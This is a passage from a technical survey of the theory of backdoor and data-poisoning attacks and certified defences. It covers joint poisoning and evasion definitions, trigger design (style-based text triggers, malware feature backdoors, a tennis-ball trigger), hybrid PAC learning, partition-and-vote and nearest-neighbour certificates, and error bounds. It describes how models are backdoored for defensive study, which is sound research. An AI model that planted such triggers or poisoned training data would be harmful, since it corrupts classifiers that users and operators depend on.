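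Two further definitions do not penalize a classifier for changing its label when the true label changes. The first counts an error only if h(x') differs from both f(x) and f(x'). With two possible labels, this excludes every x' whose true label differs from that of x, so the true rule has zero risk. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) instead lets the size of the ball depend on x. The classifier must label x correctly and give the same label throughout the largest ball around x in which the best possible predictor's label is constant. For x = 0.3 and a true cut-off of 0, it must label every score between 0 and 0.6 "spam", but it may change its label below 0. The best predictor is unknown, so this loss is also hard to estimate from data.

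### Triggers that a norm ball leaves out

A norm ball limits the size of a change, regardless of how the change affects the input's meaning. The white square in the first table has an l2 norm of 6. Adding a stroke of 20 white pixels to the top of a 1 could turn it into a 7, with a norm of only about 4.5. Any l2 ball around the 1 that contains the 1 with the square added would then also contain the 7, and a classifier with no corrupted-input error on that ball would have to call the 7 a 1. The l0 norm has the same problem because the stroke changes fewer pixels than the square. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, point out that a line across the top of a 1 ought to change the model's output, and that certificates for small changes do not cover backdoors triggered by real objects in a scene. Weber and colleagues list triggers outside norm balls as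 a limitation of their method.

Edit distance has the same problem. A radius that allows a ten-word trigger sentence also allows an attacker to insert the word "not", which can reverse a review's opinion with one edit. A paraphrase can change almost every word and keep the opinion. *BITE* (2022) describes earlier backdoor attacks that use a text's style or sentence structure as the trigger, which an attacker can produce with style-transfer or controlled-paraphrasing software. An edit-distance ball large enough to include such rewrites also contains many unrelated texts.

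Patch functions can describe these triggers because they need not be small or additive. If F is a set of allowed patch functions, the test perturbation set becomes

B(x) = {patch(x) : patch in F}.

A function that rewrites every review in the style of a sermon can belong to F, and it is consistent if the rewriting preserves each review's opinion. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also allow any transformation of the input, including flipping, squeezing or recolouring an image. Allowing such general changes means that someone has to judge whether a rewriting preserves the true label, instead of just computing a norm.

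Some triggers require no change to the test input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to classify every film review containing a certain name as positive, and people write such reviews without the attacker's help. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, call an attack trigger-less if the adversary can alter the training set but not the test input. In the notation used here, r is zero and B_0(x) contains only x, so corrupted-input risk and error-region risk both reduce to ordinary risk. As with any rare trigger, ordinary risk hardly registers such a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define the backdoor through a function Bd(x), which equals 1 when the input has the trigger feature and 0 otherwise. The corresponding error rate is

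Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x) | Bd(x) = 1],

the probability of an error among inputs that already have the feature. The feature must be rare, because a model that gives the attacker's labels to a large share of ordinary inputs cannot also be accurate on them.

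## Definitions that allow both changes at once

A definition of backdoor robustness combines the two sets that limit the adversary, A_b(S) for the training data and B_r(x) for the test input. The simplest version concerns one training set S and one test example (x, y), where y is the true label f(x). A learner L is robust at (x, y) if

L(S')(x') = y for every S' in A_b(S) and every x' in B_r(x).

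A single pair (S', x') that breaks this equation is enough for the adversary.

Setting either limit to zero gives one of the older definitions. If r = 0, x' can only be x, and the condition means that no allowed change to the training set causes an error on x. This is robustness to instance-targeted poisoning. If b = 0, the only training set is S itself, and L(S) must label every input in B_r(x) correctly, which is evasion robustness. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) recovers evasion robustness from its joint definition in this way.

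The equation above counts corrupted-input errors. Replacing y with f(x') gives the error-region version, and replacing it with L(S)(x) gives the prediction-change version usually used in work on certificates. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats training and prediction as one function of the pair (S, x). The function is robust at that pair if its output is the same for every pair (S', x') where S' is within one given distance of S and x' is within another given distance of x.

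Correctness and stability together determine the risk. Let ε be the probability that L(S) mislabels a fresh x, and let λ be the probability that some allowed pair (S', x') changes the prediction on x. The joint risk, meaning the probability that some allowed pair causes an error, then satisfies

max(ε, λ) ≤ joint risk ≤ ε + λ.

Hanneke and colleagues state this for r = 0, and the same argument covers both changes. If the prediction changes, either the old or the new prediction differs from y, and the adversary may use either pair. Conversely, if the prediction is wrong on some allowed pair, either L(S) was already wrong on x or that pair changed its prediction. A learner with ε = 3 percent and λ = 5 percent therefore has a joint risk between 5 and 8 percent.

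These definitions start from the clean S and x, but after an attack the user has only S' and x'. In *BagFlip*, Zhang and colleagues point out that a guarantee also works in reverse. If no combination of up to b changes to S' would alter the prediction, then undoing the adversary's b changes would not alter it either. Undoing deletions means inserting examples, so a user who fears deletions needs a guarantee against insertions. Nobody can check such a guarantee by trying every training set, because with 1,000 examples and ten changes there can be more than 10^30 of them.

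### Why surviving each attack alone is not enough

Suppose inputs are numbers, and S contains three examples at 0 with the label A and three at 10 with the label B. A nearest-neighbour learner gives each new input the label of the closest training example. If several examples are equally close, it takes the most common label among them. The test input is 0, whose true label is A. The adversary may insert one training example (b = 1) and move the test input by at most 1 (r = 1).

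Moving the test input alone fails, because every number from −1 to 1 is closer to 0 than to 10. Inserting a false B alone also fails, because the best place for it is at 0, where the three A's outvote it. But the adversary can insert (1, B) and then submit 1 as the test input. The closest training example is then the inserted one, so the learner outputs B.

A learner can have wide safety margins against each attack alone and still fail when they are combined. With the test input at 0, this learner withstands two insertions, and with S unchanged, it withstands any move shorter than 5. But one insertion and a move of 0.01 together defeat it, because the adversary can insert a point labeled B at 0.01 and move the test input there. No rule can derive a joint margin for this learner from the two separate margins.

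Joint robustness at x means that L withstands poisoning at every x' in B_r(x). Equivalently, every classifier L(S') with S' in A_b(S) is evasion robust at x. Separate tests cover only poisoning at x itself and evasion of the single classifier L(S). In the example, the learner withstands poisoning at 0 but not at 1. Joint robustness implies both separate kinds, because S belongs to A_b(S) and x belongs to B_r(x).

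The same gap appears in neural networks. In *PECAN*, Zhang and colleagues used backdoor attacks to break defences certified against only poisoning or only evasion. One attack targeted malware detectors. It alters certain features of harmless programs in the training set, so that the detector learns to associate the new values with harmless programs. The attacker later gives malware the same values.

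Some definitions of backdoor robustness leave evasion out. Like the criterion of Weber and colleagues, they only compare two classifiers' predictions on the same marked input:

L(S')(x') = L(S)(x').

The joint version for unchanged predictions holds at x exactly when this equation holds for all allowed S' and x', and also L(S)(x') = L(S)(x) for every x' in B_r(x). The second requirement matters when a trigger works without poisoning. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes such a trigger in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a network trained on the unmodified collection classify the photograph as "tennis ball". If B_r(x) contains the altered photograph, the changed prediction violates joint robustness but not a condition that only compares poisoned with clean training.

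### PAC learning under hybrid attacks

The pointwise definition applies to a particular S and x. Diochnos and colleagues instead extended PAC learning, which gives a guarantee over random draws, to an adversary who attacks twice. Their hybrid attack is a pair made up of a poisoner P and an evader E, who cooperate as follows:

1. The training set S arrives, with m independent examples from D and labels from the true rule f.
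2. P, who knows D and f, changes S into S' and leaves a note for E.
3. The learner trains on S' and returns the classifier h = L(S').
4. A fresh input x arrives from D. E, who knows D, f, h and the note, changes x into x'.
5. The attack succeeds on x if h(x') ≠ f(x').

For a given h, the adversarial risk is the probability of success in the last two steps:

AdvRisk(h) = Pr[h(x') ≠ f(x')], with x drawn from D and x' chosen by E.

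Let n be the dimension of the inputs. A realizable problem is PAC learnable under a class of hybrid attacks, with sample complexity m(ε, δ, n), if there is one learner L for which

Pr[AdvRisk(L(S')) > ε] ≤ δ

whenever m = m(ε, δ, n). This must hold for every n, every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every true rule f and distribution D in the problem, and every pair (P, E) in the class. The outer probability covers the draw of S and any random choices by P and L.

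The order of these requirements favours the adversary. A designer may choose L knowing the class of attacks, but that L must then withstand every pair in the class, including the one that best exploits its weaknesses. The note from P to E makes no difference if E has unlimited computing power and may choose any x' in B_r(x), because the best choice depends only on h, f and x. The note can help if E has limited computing power or must reuse the mark that P planted.

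If P makes no changes, the definition reduces to PAC learning under evasion attacks. If E makes no changes, it reduces to PAC learning under poisoning, but P must still act before x arrives. The pointwise definition with r = 0 therefore describes a stronger attack, because the adversary knows x when it changes S. Diochnos and colleagues note that corrupted-input risk can replace error-region risk in the definition. They proved that, under error-region risk, some learnable problems stop being learnable when P may delete a small fraction of S.

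### One trigger, fixed before training

Manoj and Blum define when the adversary succeeds, and the learner is robust if the adversary fails. Their setting has two labels and a true rule f in H, and each label has a probability of at least 1/50 under D. The adversary knows D, f and the set of allowed patch functions. The learner also knows this set, but not which function the adversary picks. It can draw samples from D and uses empirical risk minimization.

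The adversary's goal, which they call Problem 2, starts from a desired attack success rate 1 − ε_adv and a failure probability δ. The adversary chooses a target label t, one patch function and a number b. It then takes b random inputs whose true label is not t, patches them, labels them t and inserts them into the training set. The attack must meet three conditions:

1. Every inserted example has the form (patch(x), t), and its label is false, so that f(patch(x)) ≠ t.
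2. Some classifier in H makes no mistakes on the clean and inserted examples together.
3. For every size m of the clean set S, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, the learner returns a classifier h with Pr[h(patch(x)) = t] ≥ 1 − ε_adv, where x comes from D among inputs with f(x) ≠ t.

The second condition hides the attack during training, since the learner can fit all its data perfectly. It can also be impossible to meet. For example, suppose H is the class of thresholds on a line, the true cut-off is 0, and the adversary inserts a message with score 0.3 and the label "not spam". If S also contains an honest spam message with score 0.2, no threshold fits both. Manoj and Blum's memorization capacity measures how well H can fit planted examples alongside honest ones.

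Because of the third condition, more honest data cannot dilute the attack. The adversary chooses b once, and the attack must still work when m is so large that the inserted examples are a negligible share of the training set. No condition requires clean accuracy, but if S is large enough, any classifier in H that fits all of it will probably have low ordinary risk, so the filter will also look normal in use.

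Khaddaj and colleagues state this requirement explicitly. Their attacker sees S, picks at most a fraction α of its examples, and applies one trigger function that alters both inputs and labels. The attack must work on triggered inputs and leave performance on ordinary inputs about the same as after clean training.

A learning algorithm can be unsafe even when an attack on it fails in the sense of Problem 2. An adversary who aims for 99 percent success and reaches 60 percent has failed, but few users would accept a filter that lets through 60 percent of marked spam. A claim of robustness based on this definition therefore has to include the value of ε_adv.

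### What the adversary knows at each step

The definitions differ in how much the adversary has learned by the time it has to commit itself.

| Definition | What the adversary knows when it changes S | What it knows when it changes x |
|---|---|---|
| Joint pointwise | S, f and the test input x | L(S') and x |
| Hybrid attack | S, D and f | L(S') and x |
| Fixed trigger, training set visible | S, and it must choose the trigger now | Nothing it can still use |
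| Fixed trigger in Problem 2 | D and f but not S, and it must choose the trigger now | Nothing it can still use |

To compare the definitions fairly, we can give every adversary the same sets A_b(S) and B_r(x) and the same notion of error. Let F be the set of allowed triggers, and suppose patch(x) always lies in B_r(x). For a given S, with x drawn from D, the three risks are

Targeted = Pr[L(S')(x') ≠ f(x) for some S' in A_b(S) and some x' in B_r(x)],

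Hybrid = the largest value, over S' in A_b(S), of Pr[L(S')(x') ≠ f(x) for some x' in B_r(x)],

Trigger = the largest value, over S' in A_b(S) and patch in F, of Pr[L(S')(patch(x)) ≠ f(x)].

They always satisfy

Trigger ≤ Hybrid ≤ Targeted.

The first inequality holds because, for any S' and any trigger, whenever the trigger causes an error on x, patch(x) is an x' in B_r(x) that causes an error, so the evader in a hybrid attack can use it too. The second holds because whenever a hybrid attack with some S' succeeds on x, a targeted adversary can choose the same S' and x'. Low targeted risk therefore guarantees low hybrid risk, which guarantees low trigger risk. The proof also works for error-region risk.

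Neither implication holds in the other direction. Hybrid and Targeted differ because a hybrid attack must use one poisoned training set for all test inputs, whereas a targeted attack may use a different one for each. Suppose the test inputs in the nearest-neighbour example are 0 and 10 with equal probability. With a single insertion, a hybrid adversary can add a B near 0 or an A near 10, but not both, so Hybrid is 50 percent. A targeted adversary knows the test input in advance and inserts the example that works for it, so Targeted is 100 percent.

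The gap can be much larger. Suppose 100 senders each write 1 percent of all mail, and the filter labels a sender's mail by majority vote among that sender's training examples. S contains one message from each sender, and the adversary may insert two more but cannot alter test messages. Two false labels outvote the correct one, so the adversary can make the filter wrong about any one sender, and Targeted is 100 percent. Hybrid is only 1 percent because each poisoned filter is wrong about only one sender.

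This example also shows that low hybrid risk does not imply robustness to instance-targeted poisoning, even though a targeted poisoner does not change the test input. The converse also fails, because in the nearest-neighbour example with two test inputs, no single insertion causes an error by itself, but Hybrid is 50 percent.

Hanneke and colleagues showed that, in realizable problems, an adversary that knows the test input and replaces a fraction η of the training examples can force an error proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class. Without that knowledge, the comparable bound under nasty noise is 2η, which does not grow with d. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) explains the factor d with a set of d coins that appear equally often in the training data. An adversary that knows which coin the learner must predict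 can concentrate all its corruptions on that coin's tosses. With 20 coins and η = 1 percent, it can corrupt about 20 percent of those tosses.

Targeted risk is a suitable measure when a single decision matters. In an example by Hanneke and colleagues, a loan applicant tampers with a bank's training data to get one application approved. Targeted risk can greatly overstate the damage to a mail filter that is trained once and then handles everyone's mail. It can be 100 percent even if no single poisoned filter misclassifies every message.

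Trigger and Hybrid can also differ greatly. With the earlier spam filter, whose cut-off is at 0.1 instead of 0, an evader could bring 55 percent of messages into the range that the filter gets wrong. A trigger that adds the same number to every score can bring at most 5 percent into that range, because it moves the messages without bunching them together.

Fixing the trigger first does not weaken the adversary, however, if F contains every function that keeps patch(x) in B_r(x), L is deterministic, and the adversary knows S. The adversary can then train L on S' in advance, find the best x' for each x, and set patch(x) to that x'. Fixing the trigger first weakens an adversary only when the allowed triggers are simple or the trained classifier is hard to predict. In Problem 2, the adversary does not know S, so it cannot reproduce the training exactly.

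Manoj and Blum count only inputs whose true label is not t, so their success rates need converting to overall error rates to fit this ordering. If the labels are evenly split, a success rate of 99 percent gives an overall error rate of 49.5 percent on marked inputs. If the vulnerable label has only the minimum probability of 1/50, the overall rate is about 2 percent.

### The learner's random choices

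Many learners make random choices, for instance when they shuffle their training data. Let L_q be the learner with those choices fixed by a seed q. The adversary may or may not know q when it acts, and Gao and colleagues define a separate poisoning risk for each case. With changes to the test input added, the two risks at an example (x, y) are

Hidden = the largest value, over S' in A_b(S) and x' in B_r(x), of Pr[L_q(S')(x') ≠ y],

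Known = Pr[L_q(S')(x') ≠ y for some S' in A_b(S) and some x' in B_r(x)],

where both probabilities are over q. An adversary who knows the seed can always ignore it, so Hidden is never larger than Known, and robustness with a known seed implies robustness with a hidden one.

An adversary who knows the learner's random seed can be far more likely to succeed than one who does not. Suppose S has 100 messages, all with the label A, and the learner picks one of them at random and gives its label to every input. An adversary who may replace one message but does not know the seed succeeds only if the learner picks the replacement, which has a probability of 1 percent. An adversary who knows the seed can replace the message that the learner will pick, and so always succeeds.

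Definitions of the joint attack treat randomness in different ways. In *PECAN*, Zhang and colleagues assume that repeated training on the same data gives the same model, which a user can ensure by fixing the seeds. The guarantee then holds even if the adversary knows the seeds. In the hybrid definition of Diochnos and colleagues, the learner makes its random choices after P has acted, but E sees the resulting classifier. If the classifier also makes random choices when it predicts, it makes them after E has chosen x'.

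Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the learner's random seed need not be secret to protect against instance-targeted poisoning. For any learner with a guarantee against adversaries who do not know the seed, they constructed another with the same guarantee against adversaries who do. Let p(S, x) be the probability that the original learner, trained on S, labels x as B. The new learner draws one number q between 0 and 1 and labels x as B exactly when q ≤ p(S, x). If the true label is A, the adversary does best by maximizing p(S', x) whatever q is, so knowing q gives it no advantage. In the example with 100 messages, one replacement can raise p from 0 to 0.01, and the new learner errs only when q is at most 0.01. The argument extends to joint attacks with corrupted-input errors, where the adversary chooses S' and x' together to maximize p(S', x').

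In the agnostic setting, an adversary with a small budget can drive the error of any deterministic learner close to 1. Randomized learners can keep their error within about √(dη) of the best in H, up to logarithmic factors, even if the adversary knows the seed. Chornomaz and colleagues explain that D is fixed before the learner draws its seed, so D cannot be chosen to exploit the seed in the way it can be chosen to exploit a deterministic learner's rule.

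This construction relies on a separate worst-case training set for each test input, so it can fail when the same training set must be used for all inputs, as in a hybrid attack. Suppose every true label is A, and the adversary can choose between two poisoned sets. The first gives p = 0.5 for every input, and the second gives p = 1 for 40 percent of inputs and p = 0 for the rest. If the adversary doesn't know q, its best choice is the first set, which gives an average error of 50 percent. If it knows q, it uses the first set when q is at most 0.5, which makes every prediction wrong, and the second set otherwise, which makes 40 percent wrong. The average error is then 70 percent.

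## When only the training set is attacked

A jointly robust learner is also robust to instance-targeted poisoning, which is the case r = 0. So if instance-targeted poisoning with budget b defeats every learner for some hypothesis class, no learner for that class can satisfy a backdoor definition in which the adversary has budget b and knows x when changing S. These limits do not necessarily apply to hybrid attacks.

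### Partition and vote

One way to resist poisoning is to limit how much of the learner any single example can influence. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi divide the training set among many small classifiers, or submodels, and let them vote:

1. Choose a number of parts, k, and a hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns each example into a whole number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
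2. Divide each example's number by k. The remainder determines the example's part.
3. Train one submodel on each part.
4. For a test input x, collect one vote from each submodel and output the most common label.

Inserting or deleting an example changes only one of the k parts, so the submodels trained on the other k − 1 parts cast the same votes. For this to work, the hash must depend only on the example itself, and training on the same examples must always give the same submodel. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part and fix the random seeds.

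Suppose that 70 of 100 submodels vote for A and 30 for B. The worst that one insertion or deletion can do is turn a vote for A into a vote for B, which narrows the gap by two. After 19 such changes A still leads by at least 51 to 49, but the twentieth could produce a tie. The prediction therefore always survives 19 insertions or deletions, or 20 if ties go to A. In general, if the winner has n_A votes, the runner-up has n_B, and ties go to the runner-up, the certificate is

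(n_A − n_B − 1)/2, rounded down.

A replacement can change two votes, because the deleted example and the inserted one may belong to different parts. Nine replacements change at most 18 votes and so cannot change the prediction, but ten could produce the tie.

The true margin may be larger, since one planted example will not always change a submodel's vote. The calculation uses only the vote count, so the submodels can be any kind of neural network, but the number of submodels matters a great deal. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly labelled and certified.

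| Data | Parts k | Accuracy of one submodel | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Increasing the number of parts, k, means the adversary must overturn more votes and raises the upper limit on any certificate, which is k/2. But it also leaves each submodel with fewer examples. With 3,000 parts, a submodel that classifies digits trains on only about 20 images, yet the vote remains accurate. Photographs are harder to classify, and with 1,000 parts the vote is wrong on more than half of them even without an attack.

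If the adversary can only change labels, the inputs are trustworthy, so every submodel can learn from all of them while using only the labels in its own part. Levine and Feizi also assign examples to parts by input alone, so a relabelling changes one vote instead of two. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this version is 89.0 percent accurate and withstands 392 label changes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* extends the general version by using each example in several submodels, which improves the certificates.

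A vote can also offer some protection against triggers. If the certificate holds at an input containing the trigger, poisoning has not changed the predicted label for that input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that the backdoor then fails, unless the trigger already works on a model trained without poison.

### Votes among nearest neighbours

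Some older learning algorithms already predict by voting. The k-nearest-neighbour rule gives x the most common label among the k closest training examples, and a variant counts all examples within a fixed distance. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) showed that these votes also provide certificates. Each vote comes from a single training example, so one replacement can turn at most one vote for A into a vote for B. A majority of 70 to 30 among the 100 nearest neighbours therefore survives 19 replacements, compared with nine under partition and vote.

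On handwritten digits with 1,000 poisoned examples, the fixed-distance rule's certified accuracy was 40.8 percent higher than Deep Partition Aggregation's. Nearest-neighbour methods depend heavily on the distance measure, and Jia and colleagues got much better results on CIFAR-10 by comparing features from CLIP, a network others had already trained. Those certificates cover changes to the nearest-neighbour training set but not to CLIP's own training data.

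They also certified several test inputs together. Suppose three poisoned examples can cause an error on either of two inputs, but not on both at once. Certifying the inputs separately guarantees an accuracy of zero, while certifying them jointly guarantees one half. These figures differ for the same reason that targeted and hybrid risk differ. For the fixed-distance rule, joint certification works on groups of inputs with different predicted labels, because deleting an example labeled A takes a vote away only from inputs predicted to be A. Joint certification raised certified accuracy on the digits by 15.1 percent at 1,000 poisoned examples.

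### Budgets that grow more slowly than the training set

A vote count certifies a prediction after the vote, but it does not guarantee in advance that most votes will be lopsided. Gao and colleagues proved that most will be if the budget b grows more slowly than m. Their learner uses about √(bm) parts of about √(m/b) examples each. The table shows the result for two kinds of budget, assuming that each replacement changes one part.

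| Budget | m | Parts | Examples per part | Parts the adversary can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = √m | 10^8 | 10^6 | 100 | 1% |
| b = √m | 10^12 | 10^9 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| b = m/100 | 10^8 | 10^7 | 10 | 10% |
| b = m/100 | 10^12 | 10^11 | 10 | 10% |

When b = √m, the submodels become more accurate as m grows, and the adversary can affect a smaller share of them. When b = m/100, neither the accuracy nor the share improves as m grows.

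The rest of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose honest submodels are wrong on 2 percent of inputs on average, and the adversary can corrupt another 1 percent of the votes on any input. Then at most 3 percent of votes are wrong on average, so at most 9 percent of inputs can have a third or more of their votes wrong, since otherwise the average would exceed 3 percent. On the other 91 percent of inputs, at least two thirds of the votes are right despite the attack. The winning label therefore exceeds half the votes by at least a sixth of the parts, which is more than b once m is large. When b(m) = o(m), both the submodels' average error and the share of votes the adversary can corrupt shrink to zero as m grows, so every PAC-learnable class remains learnable with certificates.

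This learner may be improper, meaning that its classifier can lie outside H. For example, a majority vote among classifiers with straight-line boundaries in the plane can have a boundary with corners. A majority vote among threshold rules is still a threshold rule, with the median cut-off.

If the adversary cannot see the learner's random choices, a simpler method works and keeps the classifier inside H. Gao and colleagues draw √(m/b) training examples at random, discard the rest, and run an ordinary PAC learner on the sample. The chance that the sample contains any poisoned example is at most

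√(m/b) · b/m = √(b/m).

With a million examples and b = 100, the learner uses only 100 examples, and the chance of including a poisoned one is at most 1 percent. This method gives no certificate, and it fails if the adversary knows the seed.

### Half-spaces and a constant fraction

A half-space classifier is a linear classifier, so its boundary is a plane. Gao and colleagues showed that an adversary who can relabel a constant fraction of the training set, however small, can defeat every PAC learner for this class with targeted poisoning.

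Their proof uses inputs in three dimensions. Half lie on a horizontal circle above the origin and have the label A, and the other half lie on an identical circle below it and have the label B. The horizontal plane through the origin separates the two circles. Suppose the adversary may change 1 percent of the labels and wants an error on a particular input x in the upper circle. The attack relabels every training example on a short arc around x and on the directly opposite arc of the lower circle. Each arc holds a third of 1 percent of all inputs, so the attack almost certainly stays within the 1 percent limit when m is large.

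The new labels also fit a half-space perfectly, because a steeply tilted plane through the origin cuts off exactly these two arcs and separates everything else as before. The poisoned training set looks like an honest sample for the tilted plane, so a learner that succeeds on honest data must learn that plane and mislabel x. The adversary can do this for any x by moving the arcs.

An improper learner might avoid the error by treating the centre of each suspicious arc as an exception. The adversary therefore places the arc at random, so that x can be anywhere inside it. A learner with low risk on the poisoned distribution can then avoid the error on only a small share of targets. The targeted risk approaches 100 percent as m grows, because more data lets the learner fit the tilted plane more closely.

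Gao and colleagues also tested targeted poisoning on real data, using nearest neighbours, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. The methods with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be more vulnerable, and two standard techniques for reducing overfitting did not help. Gao and colleagues suggest that models that memorize their data are easier to mislead about a single input.

The critical budget also depends on the shape of D. When inputs are uniform on a sphere in n dimensions, most are far enough from the true boundary that tilting the boundary past them would require relabelling many examples, so the critical budget is on the order of m/√n. For n = 10,000, Gao and colleagues' theorems imply that a learner can certify correct predictions on 99 percent of inputs when the adversary replaces about 0.002 percent of a sufficiently large training set. If the adversary may relabel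 20 percent, every proper PAC learner has a targeted risk of at least 99 percent.

### The best possible error

When the poisoned fraction η is constant, a targeted adversary can force an error of order dη in realizable problems, where d is the VC dimension. Hanneke and colleagues found a learner that keeps the error to that order. Their learner also partitions the training set and votes, but it uses about 7ηm parts of about 1/(7η) examples each, so the size of each part does not depend on m. With a million examples and b = 100 of them poisoned, that makes 700 parts of about 1,430 examples.

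The adversary can then change at most about one part in seven. Hanneke and colleagues use one in six to allow for rounding. If fewer than a sixth of the honest submodels are wrong on x, fewer than a third are wrong after the attack, and the vote is correct. The probability that a sixth or more are wrong is at most six times a submodel's average error. One known algorithm has an average error of at most d/(n + 1) after n examples, which here is at most 7dη. The total error is therefore at most 42dη, or about 1.3 percent when d = 3 and η = 0.01 percent.

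This bound also applies to half-spaces. It is consistent with the impossibility result, which concerns learners whose honest error falls to zero as m grows. Hanneke and colleagues' learner trains each submodel on at most about 1/(7η) examples, which makes it resistant to poisoning but keeps its honest error from falling to zero. In the attack on the two circles, fewer than one in ten of the parts would contain a relabelled example, so the tilted plane would not affect most submodels.

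To show that no learner can do much better, Hanneke and colleagues take d inputs that H can label in every possible way. One is very common, and each of the others has probability η/2. A rare input appears about ηm/2 times in the training set on average, and at least half the time it appears no more than ηm times. In that case, an adversary who knows that x is one of these inputs can relabel all its copies, which leaves the learner with no information about its true label. The learner then errs on x about half the time, even if it is randomized. Since a rare input comes up with probability (d − 1)η/2, the forced error grows in proportion to dη. The proved lower bound is dη/32, as long as that is below 1 percent, and its constant is far from the one in the upper bound.

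*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a similar rule for learning in general. If accurate predictions require n clean examples, a training set of size m should tolerate only about m/n poisoned ones. For a class with VC dimension d, reaching risk ε takes roughly d/ε examples, so the error is again about dη. If the conjecture is true, partitioning the training set and voting with the most data-efficient submodels is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

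Matters are worse in the agnostic setting, where even the best rule in H makes mistakes. Suppose there is only one input, and its label is A or B with equal probability. No rule can err less than half the time. Now let a majority-vote learner see 10,000 such labels. The counts are almost always within 200 of an even split, so an adversary who can change slightly more than 200 labels, about 2 percent, can choose which label is in the majority. The adversary knows the target's label and chooses the opposite one, so the learner is wrong nearly every time. With a million labels, changing about 0.2 percent is enough. Other deterministic learners also have a point at which a small change in the data reverses the output.

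Randomness removes the sharp tipping point. For the coin, Chornomaz and colleagues take a majority vote over a random sample of about 1/η training labels. If η is 0.01 percent, the sample has 10,000 labels, of which one is poisoned on average. A single label changes the result of a vote that size only about 1 percent of the time. The error therefore exceeds the unavoidable 50 percent by an amount on the order of √η, which is 1 percentage point here.

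They also proved that this rate is the best possible. Let F(p) be the probability that a learner outputs A on honest data in which a share p of the labels is A. For η = 0.01 percent, a learner that performs well without an attack must have F near 0 when p is 49 percent and near 1 when p is 51 percent. These values of p are 200 steps of size η apart, so F must rise by at least about half a percentage point in one of the steps. An adversary can move the data by that step in whichever direction makes an error more likely, depending on the target's label. With d coins, the adversary can use its whole budget on the target coin, so the rate becomes √(dη) instead of √η. The biases must be chosen independently at random, because otherwise the learner could infer one coin's bias from the others.

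For a general class, Chornomaz and colleagues pick a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to e^(−t·error), where "error" is its share of mistakes on the training set. Changing a fraction η of the examples changes each error by at most η, and so each probability by a factor of at most e^(2tη). A larger t favours accurate hypotheses more strongly but makes the choice easier to manipulate. With N hypotheses, choosing t to balance these effects gives an excess error of about √(η log N). For an infinite class, they use a small random sample, which probably contains no poisoned examples, to select a finite set of representative hypotheses. The final bound is √(dη) up to logarithmic factors.

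When dη = 0.0001, the realizable rate is 0.01 percent and the agnostic rate is 1 percent, ignoring constants. With constants included, the realizable bound of 42dη is 0.42 percent, but the explicit upper bound in the agnostic theorem exceeds 100 percent and so guarantees nothing. More data does not remove the agnostic limit, because for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which the adversary can force an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes.

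### Certificates that a prediction is correct

A vote certificate does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) add a correctness requirement in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*. Their learner either abstains or outputs a label y and a level η. The label must be correct if the true rule belongs to H and the adversary replaced at most a fraction η of the training set. An adversary within this limit may still be able to make the learner abstain.

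For example, a training set has 20 messages with scores 1 to 20, the first ten labeled "not spam" and the rest "spam", and H contains all threshold rules. For a new message with score 5.5, any threshold that labels it "spam" misclassifies at least the five messages with scores 6 to 10. If the adversary replaced at most four messages, the true rule makes at most four mistakes on this training set, so it must label the new message "not spam". The learner outputs that label with η = 4/20. For a new message with score 9.5, a rule can label it "spam" and make only one mistake on the training set, so the learner cannot tolerate even one replacement.

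The general method considers every rule in H that makes at most ηm mistakes on the training set and certifies x if all these rules give it the same label. Balcan and colleagues implement this with empirical risk minimization. For each possible label, they add m + 1 copies of x with that label to force the best rule to assign it, then compare how many mistakes the resulting rules make on the original data.

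No other learner with this guarantee can certify more inputs against every attack with the same budget. The proof uses the same kind of tie as the proof of the bound for nasty noise. If another rule in H disagrees with the true one about x and about at most 2b training examples, the adversary can relabel half of those examples, and either rule could then be the true one. The method can still certify more than 80 percent of inputs when 1 percent of a large training set is poisoned, if the rules are half-spaces through the origin and the inputs are uniform over a nine-dimensional ball.

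On the two circles, however, the learner has to abstain on almost every new input, even with no poisoning. For any x outside the training set, some tilted plane cuts off an arc that contains x but no training example, so it fits the data perfectly but disagrees with the horizontal plane about x. Flexible classes have this problem on every new input. If H contains every function on the number line, or neural networks that can fit any labels, both labels of a new input are compatible with the training set, and the guarantee is vacuous.

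Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, address this by measuring how complicated each rule is. Given x and an assumed limit b on the number of examples the adversary inserted, their learner outputs a label y and two complexity levels, c_low and c_high. Some rule of complexity c_low gives x the label y and makes at most b mistakes on the training set. Every rule that gives x another label and makes at most b mistakes has complexity at least c_high. So y is correct if the adversary inserted at most b examples and the true rule has complexity below c_high.

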